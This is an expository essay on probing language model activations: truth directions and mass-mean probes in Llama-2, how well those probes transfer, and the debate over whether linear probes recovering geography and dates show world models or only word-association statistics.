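For every token in a statement, the model produces an activation at each of its dozens of layers, and a probe needs one of these activations. Marks and Tegmark chose it with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Their prompt starts with two examples, a true statement about Tokyo followed by "TRUE" and a false one about Hanoi followed by "FALSE". It ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and the model supplies the answer. A second version replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

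They ran the Toronto prompt first and saved every activation. Then they ran the Chicago prompt, replaced one token's activation at one layer with its saved counterpart, and let the later layers run as usual. After each swap they recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), where P is the model's probability for the next token. A large increase means that the swapped activation carried information the model used to reach its answer. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where that information is.

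In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations mattered. The first is over the name of the city and probably just represents that city, such as Chicago or Toronto. The last is over the end of the prompt and holds the answer itself, since passing those activations straight to the model's output step gives words such as "true" and "TRUE". The middle group is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

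The position of this middle group suggests that the model collects information about the whole statement there, as it seems to do with headlines. Patching can't establish that this information is about truth, because the swapped activation carries over everything that differs between the two runs, including which city the statement named. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that it is about truth and tested this in the rest of the paper. The 7-billion-parameter model also gathers information at the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter model does so for cities but not for translations, so the best place for a probe depends somewhat on the model and the text.

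For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose to use the activations at the full stop in layer 15 of 40. For the visualizations and probes, they then gave the model only the statements, without the worked examples. The input no longer included a prompt to judge whether a statement was true, so any separation between true and false statements comes from what the model computes by default.

### Opposed, perpendicular and aligned directions

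In the two larger models, true and false statements form visibly separate groups along the top two principal components of these activations for most curated datasets, even though the components are computed without labels. The sentences within a curated dataset are nearly identical in form and topic, so little besides truth varies. The separation therefore doesn't mean that truth is the most prominent thing Llama-2 represents.

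In their interactive charts of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Marks and Tegmark found that the "larger than" statements spread out along a second axis, apparently according to the size of the difference between the two numbers. To their surprise, the true and false groups were no closer together when the two numbers were close than when they were far apart. Among the conjunctions, the statements with the same country in both halves formed a small separate cluster.

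True and false statements in the uncurated sets mostly don't separate along those sets' own top components. The company statements, for example, form three clusters because the set uses three sentence templates. But when Marks and Tegmark plotted other datasets along the top component of the city statements, true and false statements often separated, even in the uncurated common claims and factual recall sets. This is better evidence for a shared direction than any single plot, because they computed the axis from the city statements alone.

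Other pairs of datasets have different truth directions. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for plain city statements is opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions are roughly at right angles around layers 11 and 12, and they line up by layer 15.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature, such as close association, that goes with truth in one dataset and against it in the other. A little geometry shows how that would produce the rotation. Let truth and association have perpendicular directions, and let them separate the true statements from the false ones by s and a respectively. The vector from the average false statement to the average true one is then (s, a) for the plain set and (s, −a) for the negated set. The angle φ between these vectors satisfies

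cos φ = (s² − a²) / (s² + a²)

The angle between the directions is 143 degrees (a cosine of −0.8) when association is three times as strong as truth, 90 degrees when the two are equally strong, and 37 degrees when truth is three times as strong as association. So a truth feature that grows from layer to layer relative to the association feature is enough to produce the rotation, even if the truth direction itself stays fixed.

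Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same sequence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model with 32 layers. They fitted a probe to the plain city statements at every layer and tested it on the negated ones. From layers 4 to 10 it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, and by the middle layers it ranked them correctly. They also estimated how much of the truth-related variation lies along a direction that flips with negation and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1, at layer 12 they were both about 0.33, and in the middle layers the direction that ignores negation took over. (The same experiments found clear limits once a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.)

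Model size seems to have a similar effect to depth. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons cluster by superficial features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as they would if the model mainly represented whether the first number is bigger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separate in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark take this to suggest that larger models form more general concepts, and that later layers may do so too. Their charts for conjunctions fit this account, since true and false conjunctions separate four layers later than single statements about cities. Still, the evidence on size comes from three models in one family, and in the 13-billion-parameter model the directions lined up for cities but not for numbers.

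### The mass-mean probe

Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a yes-or-no linear probe. It chooses weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible, which is a sensible way to classify activations. Marks and Tegmark noticed that it can be a poor way to find the direction along which a model represents a feature, and proposed something simpler. Take the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtract the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

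θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The mass-mean probe then gives the probability that an activation x belongs to a true statement as σ(θᵀx), where x has had the dataset's mean subtracted and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe requires only computing two averages.

To see how the methods come apart, suppose that activations have two numbers and that truth lies along (1, 0). The average true statement is at (2, 0) and the average false one at (−2, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, moves activations along the diagonal (1, 1), and there is a little other variation along (1, −1). Four true statements might look like this:

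| True statement | Mass-mean, weights (4, 0) | Logistic regression, weights (2, −1) | Corrected, weights (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| (−1, −3) | −4 | 1 | 7 |
| (3, −1) | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The four false statements have the same coordinates and readings as the true ones, but with the signs reversed, such as (1, 3) for (−1, −3). A positive reading means "true".

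The mass-mean probe gets the second statement wrong because the unrelated feature makes that statement's first number negative. Logistic regression does better. When a line can separate the two groups, its direction converges to the one with the widest gap between them, which here is (2, −1). The second number then serves as an estimate of the unrelated feature, and subtracting it removes some of that feature's effect.

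That makes (2, −1) a good direction for sorting statements but misleading as the direction of truth. Since (2, −1) = 3 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), adding it to an activation raises truth and lowers the unrelated feature. The mass-mean direction points along truth alone. (When Marks and Tegmark later pushed activations along the directions they had found, the mass-mean directions usually changed the model's answers most.) The example assumes that the unrelated feature is balanced between true and false statements. If it isn't, the averages pick it up too, so the choice of data still matters.

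The last column contains a correction that restores the lost accuracy. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting μ⁺ from the true ones and μ⁻ from the false ones, so that it describes only the variation within each group. Suppose that each group follows a normal distribution with this same covariance. The log odds that x is true rather than false are then

log [P(x | true) / P(x | false)] = −½(x − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁺) + ½(x − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁻)

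The terms quadratic in x cancel. If the data are centered and half the statements are true, the constants cancel too, leaving θᵀΣ⁻¹x. The corrected probe is therefore σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), which is the same as linear discriminant analysis, published by R. A. Fisher in 1936. In the example, the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and Σ⁻¹θ is proportional to (5, −4). The corrected probe classifies all eight statements correctly.

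Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression also arrives at Σ⁻¹θ. Their version has the advantage of keeping the feature's direction, θ, separate from the adjustment for interference. They apply the adjustment only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, since the unrelated features will differ in another dataset. The estimate of Σ is also unreliable in practice, because a training set of about 1,200 city statements is too small to determine the variation in 5,120 dimensions.

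### Transfer from one topic to another

If Llama-2 has a single direction for truth, a probe fitted to one kind of statement should work on others. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes by logistic regression, mass-mean probing and CCS. They fitted each probe to one of four sets of statements: those about cities, those about cities together with their negations, "larger than" comparisons, or "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together. They then tested each probe on all the true/false datasets.

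In their most striking result, probes fitted only to number comparisons classify more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, with all three methods and in both the 13- and the 70-billion-parameter model. The two kinds of statement share almost no words or subject matter, so a probe that had learned about number words could not use them to classify the translations.

The result is odd for the 13-billion-parameter model, where the two kinds of comparison separate in opposite directions, but the geometry of the rotation explains how it can happen. If one set of statements separates along (s, a) and the opposite statements along (s, −a), then s is what the two sets share and a is the conflicting feature. Training on both sets averages the two directions to (s, 0), so the conflicting feature cancels, however strong it is, and only s remains.

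Adding opposite statements to the city training data also improved the probe's average accuracy on new datasets. Most of that gain came from the negated translations, so the probe may mainly have learned how to handle "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" statements is harder to dismiss, because the number comparisons look nothing like the other datasets.

Probes also transferred better in larger models. Mass-mean probes did worse than the other two methods in the 7-billion-parameter model but about as well in the larger ones. Asking the model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was a surprisingly weak alternative to probing.

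Marks and Tegmark center their data and fit the probes without a constant term, which makes the test easier because a probe doesn't have to find the right cut-off between true and false on a new topic. The results are good evidence for a common direction, but they don't show that a probe reading of, say, 3 means the same thing for a statement about a city as for one about a translation.

It isn't clear why these probes succeeded where the ones that Levinstein and Herrmann tested had failed. The statements were cleaner, but the models, layers and token positions also differed. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last word of each statement at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, whereas Marks and Tegmark probed the full stop at a layer less than halfway through their model. The contrast is sharpest for CCS, which had done little better than chance on LLaMA 30b but worked well here with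 negated pairs of the same general kind.

Marks and Tegmark ran a second check on whether the directions track only probability. They had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens, ended each with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token, and fitted a probe to the difference. This probe learns about probability from text that has nothing to do with facts. It classified the plain translations well, as expected from the correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements are less probable than false ones. The directions fitted to true and false statements must therefore carry something besides probability, although that could be what most people believe rather than what is true.

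*How well do truth probes generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested probes on a much wider range of material. It used eight ways of fitting a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, Meta's conversation-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter model. This produced about 1,500 probes, each tested on every dataset. The score compares a probe's accuracy on a dataset it wasn't fitted to with the accuracy that probes fitted to that dataset can reach. Probes up to layer 9 did poorly, but 36% of those from layer 13 onwards recovered more than 80% of the achievable accuracy.

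The best probe, a mass-mean probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8%. It was trained on statements from a topic-classification task about which category a passage belongs to. These are very different from statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, which suggests that the direction isn't specific to Marks and Tegmark's templates. However, nearly two-thirds of the probes in the later layers fell short of 80%. The covariance correction improved results on familiar data but worsened them on unfamiliar data, and Marks confirmed in the comments that the original experiments had shown the same thing.

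In the post's tests, the true/false statements from *The Geometry of Truth*, apart from the conjunctions, were among the worst for transfer to or from other datasets. Marks suspected that pairing plain statements with their negations was partly responsible, since this usually made transfer to other plain statements slightly worse in the 13-billion-parameter model. For instance, a probe fitted to cities alone did better on the translations than one fitted to cities and their negations. The disjunctions had never transferred well to or from the other datasets, and Marks did not know why.

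## The case that word associations explain the map

When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Gurnee and Tegmark in October 2023, he had "little doubt in the results" but objected to calling them evidence of a world model. He argued that something in a network can correlate with location without representing it, and that a correlation can't replace a map. He endorsed a sarcastic comparison by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati with Google Search, where the number of hits partly correlates with physical reality. Nobody concludes from this that Google Search has a model of physics, or would trust its hit counts to guide a household robot.

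Davis makes a similar point about the cities that the published map places in the Atlantic. If that map were Llama-2's knowledge of location, the model should use it to answer questions, including whether Newark is off the coast of the United States.

The misplaced cities are weaker evidence against Llama-2 than they look, because a least-squares probe makes such errors whenever a name is ambiguous. Suppose the activation for "Newark" fits the city in New Jersey with probability 0.7 and the English town of Newark-on-Trent with probability 0.3. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average of the two positions, about 44 degrees north and 52 degrees west, which is in the ocean some 250 km south of Newfoundland. The probe would make this error even if the model had both possibilities right. But this defense also means that the published plot is not literally the model's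 map.

Davis also noticed that the probe's longitude scale runs from −180 to 180 degrees without wrapping around, so it puts neighboring islands at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west 358 degrees apart. The researchers chose this scale, however, and the later probe on Llama-3 avoided the problem by predicting points on a globe.

Marcus thinks a model of the world is something a system can reuse in navigation, robotics or graphics. He would expect a system that understood what a map is to read an invented one and work out whether the road between two kingdoms has to cross a third. He also doubted that large language models recovered geography from text any better than the older techniques.

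### Maps from text before 2023

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". They took samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from the mid-1990s, each three to five million words long, and counted how often every word appeared in every paragraph. They then used latent semantic analysis to compress each word's counts into 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar paragraphs get similar numbers, even if they never appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan compared the numbers for 50 large American cities and used a standard algorithm to arrange the cities on a plane, placing cities with similar numbers close to each other.

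No coordinates went into this procedure, so the geography in the result can't have come from the labels, as it can with a probe. Louwerse and Zwaan then compared the arrangement with the real map, using a correlation designed for two dimensions. It was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet of paper, their average map scored 0.56. (The students were much better on latitude and longitude taken separately, with correlations above 0.8.)

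Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have made cities in the same state look similar. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion-word corpus, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlation was 0.32.

Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that this kind of analysis can't distinguish the true arrangement from one with north and south reversed. They argue that even a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation.

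Later studies fitted a readout to known coordinates, as the work on Llama-2 would go on to do. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted a regression that predicted facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from the Word2Vec vectors for their names. These vectors were static embeddings trained on 100 billion words of news. For cities left out of the fit, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88. The similarity of the vectors, without any fitting, gave a correlation about half as strong.

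Their map also moved Nauru and French Polynesia from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are, and shifted Panama and Nicaragua towards South America. Gupta and colleagues suspected that these errors were cultural, and that the vectors put these places near others that people write about in the same way.

In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues used word vectors to predict cities' locations as points on a sphere, so their map had no edge at 180 degrees longitude. They fitted a linear readout to 124 frequently mentioned cities and tested it on 316 others. Placing the cities at random would give an average error of 10,007 km, a quarter of the way around the Earth. The best vectors came from latent semantic analysis of Wikipedia and gave a mean error of 1,437 km and a median error of 1,159 km. GloVe vectors trained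 on 6 billion words gave a median error of 2,116 km.

Most of the worst errors were for cities that share a name with someone more famous. Kobe has the same vector as the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck, North Dakota, has the same vector as the German chancellor. Konkol and colleagues had already removed cities with obviously ambiguous names. They found no clear relation between how often a city's name occurs and the size of the readout's error.

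The study closest to Gurnee and Tegmark's found the least geographic information. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put the names of 3,527 cities into sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted probes to the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, accurate enough to identify the continent but not much more. None of the models was significantly better than Word2Vec. GPT-2, the only one trained like Llama-2 to predict the next word, did worst on nearly every test. But the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa located places better than the smaller ones, which Liétard and colleagues took as a sign that text contains more geographic information than the small models had extracted.

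Gurnee and Tegmark cite all four studies. They reply that the older work covered only "a few hundred well known cities" and found fairly weak correlations. They add that Liétard and colleagues probably found so little because their largest model had 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as the largest Llama-2. The first reply is fair to Louwerse and Zwaan, and mostly to Konkol and colleagues, but not to Gupta and colleagues, who used 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88.

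The reply about size is better, and Godey and colleagues later found steady gains with size, which support it. The reply explains why small language models did badly, but leaves open how well Word2Vec would do on the same places as Llama-2. Sebastian Ruder made this complaint in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a review of the paper that was friendlier than Marcus's criticism. He called the finding "pretty cool" but not very surprising, and wanted to see older models used as baselines.

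### The same lists with word vectors

Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, ran that comparison in 2026. In the latest version of the study, from October, Barenholtz uses the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released, keeps their split into training and test items, and fits the same kind of linear probe to static word vectors instead of activations. Names of several words get the average of their words' vectors, so "Salt Lake City" is represented by the mean of the vectors for "salt", "lake" and "city".

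The table gives R² for three sets of word vectors. The third, fastText, builds its vectors partly from fragments of words. The vocabularies cover 85% to 92% of the places and nearly all of the people. Each score is for only the test items that the vectors cover. For comparison, the table also includes Garg's predictor, which used only counts of short letter sequences.

| Input | World places | Year of death |
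|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| Word2Vec, averaged | 0.560 | 0.421 |
| fastText, averaged | 0.590 | 0.574 |
| Spelling alone | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.881 | 0.785 |

Averaged word vectors account for about half of the variance, which is a lot for a method that gives "Paris" the same vector whether it means the city or a person. Llama-2 clearly does better than these older techniques on the same items, which settles one of Marcus's doubts.

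The spelling result makes the word averages less impressive. Garg's letter counts contain no information about which words occur near each other, yet they do slightly better than the averages on both lists. Names from the same country tend to share words and spellings, so the word averages may work partly because they reflect the language of the name. fastText's lead over the other two sets of vectors also suggests this.

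An early version of the study used only 100 cities and 194 famous people. Word vectors in that version reached an R² of between 0.66 and 0.87 on latitude and longitude, close to the published figures for Llama-2. Barenholtz expected the small sample to understate what word vectors could do, but the scores fell on the longer list, which included many lakes, railway stations and obscure towns. Famous cities are an easy case for word associations because people write about them so much.

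Barenholtz also tested which words the readout depends on by removing their directions from the GloVe vectors. Removing the directions spanned by 68 country names lowered R² for latitude, initially 0.47, by 0.095. Removing those of comparable random sets of words lowered it by 0.032 on average. Climate words and region names mattered less than country names but more than random words. Most of the signal survived each removal, so no single category of word accounts for it.

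Averaging doesn't distinguish one Kobe from another, so Barenholtz tried a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate 300-number vector for the subject of each Wikipedia article. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures.

On those items, the entity vectors reach an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, matching Pythia-2.8B. For year of death, they reach 0.80 with just 300 fixed numbers per person, learned from text. That is about as good as the activations of Llama-2-7B, which reach 0.82 on nearly the same people. This seriously weakens the case for treating the timeline's R² as evidence of more than association.

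The case is weaker for places. On the places that have entity vectors, Llama-2-7B scores about 0.9 with a median error of 758 km, while the vectors score 0.79 with a median error of 2,448 km.

The gap between entity vectors and Llama-2 looks modest in R² and large in kilometers because the two measures weight errors differently. Entity vectors leave about twice as much variance unexplained, so their root-mean-square error is only about 1.4 times as large as Llama-2's, but their median error is 3.2 times as large. R² is based on squared errors, so it depends mostly on the places predicted to be on the wrong continent and understates how much better Llama-2 does on a typical place.

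### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's remaining lead consists mostly of putting items into the right group. As shown earlier, a predictor given only a place's country or a person's century of death gets an R² of 0.96 or more, well above any Llama-2 model. For the timeline, Barenholtz also tested much coarser groups, dividing history into three eras at 500 and 1400 and giving every person the average date for their era. Everyone from Joan of Arc to Carl Sagan therefore receives the same date, yet the R² is 0.80, slightly more than the 0.785 that Llama-2-7B gets on the full list.

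One can test what a probe recovers beyond group membership by subtracting each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlating the remainders. On this measure, a probe gets credit for putting Milan north of Palermo but not for putting every Italian town at the center of Italy. The correlation within countries is 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.20 and 0.12 in Pythia-2.8B. Within centuries, the correlation is 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B, and about 0.05 for GloVe and Word2Vec.

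These scores are poor for a map and worse for a timeline. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only 12% of the variance in latitude within countries.

But the probe was fitted to minimize total error, and nearly all the variance is between countries, so the fit gave little weight to differences within them. Barenholtz's own follow-up predicts each activation from the place's country, subtracts the prediction and fits a new probe to the remainder. The overall R² drops to almost nothing, as it should once the country's contribution is removed, but the correlation within countries rises to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The activations contained a good deal more information about where a place is in its country than the original probe had picked up.

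This finer information might still come from simple word associations. To test that, Barenholtz also removed the part of the remainder that the averaged GloVe vectors could predict linearly. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equally large random part of the remainder left them at 0.54 and 0.52, so some of the order within countries is shared with the word vectors, but most of it remains when the shared part is removed.

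This is the study's best evidence for the other side. Llama-2-7B has information about position beyond the country and beyond what a linear map can recover from averaged word vectors. That information could still consist of labels for states and provinces, which would put Iowa north of Texas without any map of the United States. Averaged GloVe vectors are also the crudest baseline, so subtracting what the entity vectors predict might have removed more of this information.

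The same procedure supports the critics when applied to time. Removing the century leaves a correlation of 0.13 within centuries, and then removing the part shared with GloVe reduces it to 0.03. Llama-2-7B represents little about the order of deaths within a century, and almost all of that overlaps with word vectors.

### Leaving out continents and periods

Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data but kept its neighbors in. Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, fitting the probe to four continents and testing it on the fifth. The table gives the median error in degrees.

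| Continent left out | GloVe, latitude | GloVe, longitude | Llama-2-7B, latitude | Llama-2-7B, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 | 32.9 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 | 141.9 | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 | 76.9 | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 | 38.7 | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 | 168.2 | 54.4 | 147.8 |

When the same places are split at random, Llama-2-7B's median errors are about 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude. When continents are left out instead, its R² over all the predictions falls from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. GloVe's scores are −0.52 and −0.89, and the scores for Pythia and Word2Vec are also negative.

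Zero is the wrong yardstick for these scores. Suppose that a probe learns nothing it can transfer and puts each missing continent at the average position of the other four. If the five continents are equally large and all the variation is between them, a continent whose center lies a distance m from the overall average gets a prediction m/4 away on the opposite side. The error is 5m/4, and

R² = 1 − (5/4)² = −0.56

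This is only a rough guide because the real continents aren't equal, but Llama-2-7B's two scores fall on either side of it. A probe that placed the Americas or Oceania at the average longitude of everywhere else would miss by roughly 150 degrees, and the actual probe missed by about that much.

A perfect globe would also fail the longitude test, however. A point on the equator at longitude θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) in the plane of the equator. Fit a linear probe for longitude to points spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees east, roughly the half of the world that remains when the Americas are missing. The result is

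θ̂ = 90 − 73 cos θ

in degrees, which is never off by more than about 17 degrees in that half of the world. For a point at 90 degrees west, cos θ is 0 and the prediction is 90 degrees east, on the opposite side of the Earth. A model with flawless geography could therefore misplace the Americas even more badly than Llama-2 did, because longitude isn't a linear function of position on a globe.

The same explanation does not work for latitude, which depends only on distance from the plane of the equator and works the same way on every continent. A model that represented the Earth as either a globe or a flat map should therefore have passed. Llama-2-7B is off by 34 degrees on Europe's latitudes and 54 on Oceania's. It does well only on Asia, whose latitudes are close to the average of the other continents'.

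This is good evidence that the probe predicts latitude largely from regional features, as in the toy model with labels for Europe, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. Many different weightings fit four continents equally well, and ridge regression penalizes large weights. If country features are large and a general latitude direction is faint, the probe will use the country features even though the direction exists.

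Llama-2 does better on time. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of nearly equal size and left out each block in turn. The table gives the median error in years.

| Period left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |

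Overall, Llama-2-7B has an R² of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for Pythia and −0.11 for GloVe. Every model does badly on the first and last blocks, where the probe has to extrapolate. The block from 1600 to 1814 is the most informative, because the average date of the remaining figures is centuries earlier, so guessing that average would produce a large error. Llama-2-7B's error of 97 years in this block is no worse than its error of 101 years on a random split.

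GloVe's error also rises only slightly, from 174 years on a random split to 183, when the probe has to bridge a gap of two centuries. A probe on word associations therefore shows the same ability as one on Llama-2, but less accurately, with nearly twice the error.

### How far the argument goes

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even on places and people left out of the fit, would be expected whether or not a language model has a model of the world. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack one. Llama-2's lead could come from a more sophisticated use of word associations or from something different in kind, and the study can't fully separate the two.

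The entity vectors have two advantages over Llama-2. Each vector is already tied to a particular Kobe, whereas the model has to infer from the name which one is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once the right referent is known. They are not a rival theory of how Llama-2 locates a place.

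The other baseline probably errs in the opposite direction. Averaging ignores word order, so it is likely to understate what associations alone can do.

Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings for the tokens in a name, and predictions from these averages were still less accurate than predictions from the later layers. Most of the gain therefore comes from processing the name in context, which rules out the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the map is already present in the model's vocabulary. But here too, most of the added accuracy comes from getting the country or the century right.

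Barenholtz tested Llama-2 models only up to 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims concern the 70-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and Tegmark's figures give little reason to expect the larger model to transfer better to an unseen continent, since errors on left-out countries hardly changed with model size. But the figures don't show how much order within countries would remain in the larger model after the same removal of country labels.

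A defender of the world-model reading can also question the premise that static word vectors contain no model of the world. They could count a linear readout of latitude as an ingredient of a world model and accept that GloVe has some of the ingredients too. This is consistent, but it makes the claim about Llama-2 much less interesting. Few people were impressed when Gupta and colleagues reported geography in word vectors in 2015, and nobody called it a literal world model.

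None of these comparisons addresses the evidence about cause and effect. Static vectors produce no text, so they can't be a baseline for experiments that change an activation and observe the output.

Barenholtz recommends that researchers report every probing result next to a static baseline on the same items, and gives an example from outside geography. Sofroniew and colleagues reported that directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, encode emotions. They used stories that never name the emotion as evidence that these were more than directions for emotion words. Barenholtz took similar stories from an independent replication and averaged their word vectors. A simple linear method then picked the right emotion out of twelve between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still mention an arrest, a lost job and a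 departed wife, and those words tend to appear in the same contexts as "desperate".

Barenholtz suggests more informative tests, using places and people whose location or date differs from what their names and the words near them in text would lead one to expect. Paris, Texas, would qualify. Its name would shift a prediction towards France, so a probe that still placed the town near Dallas would be detecting information the model had computed about the town itself.

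## How word statistics produce a map, and what shape it has in the model

If places that lie close together also appear together more often in text, word associations contain information about distance, and a method that compresses them may lay the places out like a map. Word associations and a map may therefore not be rival explanations of a probe's success, although comparing Llama-2 with word vectors treats them that way. A theory published in 2026 works out when such a layout arises and what it looks like. The theory also bears on whether a model arranges places and dates along straight directions at all, which a good probe score doesn't settle.

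### Five towns in a row

In a simple example, five towns, A to E, are evenly spaced along a road. A table scores how often their names occur together but doesn't include their positions. Neighboring towns score 1 and towns further apart score 0. Each town also has a score with itself, which is 1 for the three middle towns and 2 for the two end towns, so every town's scores add up to 3.

Static word embeddings compress such a table by finding its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of five values, one per town. If we replace each town's value with the sum of all five values, weighted by that town's scores, the result is the original list multiplied by one number, the eigenvalue. The first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 3 and the same value for every town, so it carries no information about position. The second is proportional to (0.951, 0.588, 0, −0.588, −0.951). For town A, the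 weighted sum is 2 × 0.951 + 0.588 = 2.49, which is 2.618 times 0.951. The same factor works for the other four towns, so the eigenvalue is 2.618.

The second eigenvector is half a wave stretched along the road, and the next two are faster waves:

| Town | Position | Slowest wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.951 | 0.809 | 0.588 |
| B | 1 | 0.588 | −0.309 | −0.951 |
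| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −0.588 | −0.309 | 0.951 |
| E | −2 | −0.951 | 0.809 | −0.588 |

The slowest wave has a correlation of 0.996 with position, so a linear probe using it alone would reach an R² of 0.992. The second wave doesn't help, because it has the same value at both ends of the road. Adding the third wave makes the fit exact, with each town's position equal to 1.992 times the slowest wave plus 0.180 times the third.

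So the order and spacing of the towns come from the co-occurrence table. The probe sets only the scale and which end is positive, since an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

### From co-occurrence to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general version of this result for static word embeddings. They measure the association between words i and j as

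M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance would produce, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Methods such as Word2Vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

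The main assumption is that, for words naming points in space or time, M depends only on the distance between the points. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both points by the same amount leaves M unchanged. If the points are evenly spaced, the eigenvectors are then waves. In text from Wikipedia, the association between two years falls off roughly exponentially with the interval Δx between them, as e^(−Δx/σ). For a line with two ends, the nth wave then has the amplitude

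a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

where k_n is the wave's frequency. With σ = 1, on a line running from −1 to 1, the first wave has a frequency of about 2 and an amplitude of 0.63, while the fifth has a frequency of about 8 and an amplitude of 0.18. The largest principal components of the word vectors are therefore the ones that vary most slowly over the map or timeline.

The theory's decoding proposition says how well a linear probe can do with only the r largest components. Let ε² be the share of the variance in position that the probe fails to explain, so that R² = 1 − ε². For a large, evenly spaced grid in D dimensions whose edges wrap around, and provided that slower waves have larger eigenvalues, some linear probe achieves

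ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V_D)^(1/D) − √D/2]

Here V_D is 2 for a line and π for a plane. On a line, 21 components are enough to guarantee an ε² of about 0.06 or less. In a plane, the same guarantee takes about 360. The proof has the probe add up waves to approximate a straight ramp, and the error is whatever the missing fast waves would have contributed. (The five towns do much better than this bound because their road has two ends. On a ring, the waves also have to reproduce the jump in position where the last town meets the first.)

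Karkada and colleagues suggest that this explains Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few dozen principal components of Llama-2's activations already carry a good deal of information about position. On this account, further components add finer spatial detail, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark thought those components mainly helped to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees.

### How well the predictions hold

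To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings for 25,000 words on 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. They fitted probes to the vectors for 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020, and the error on those years fell at about the predicted rate as the number of components grew. For the years from 1700 to 2020, plotting one component against another gives the looping curves that the theory predicts, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the association between two years no longer depends only on the interval between them.

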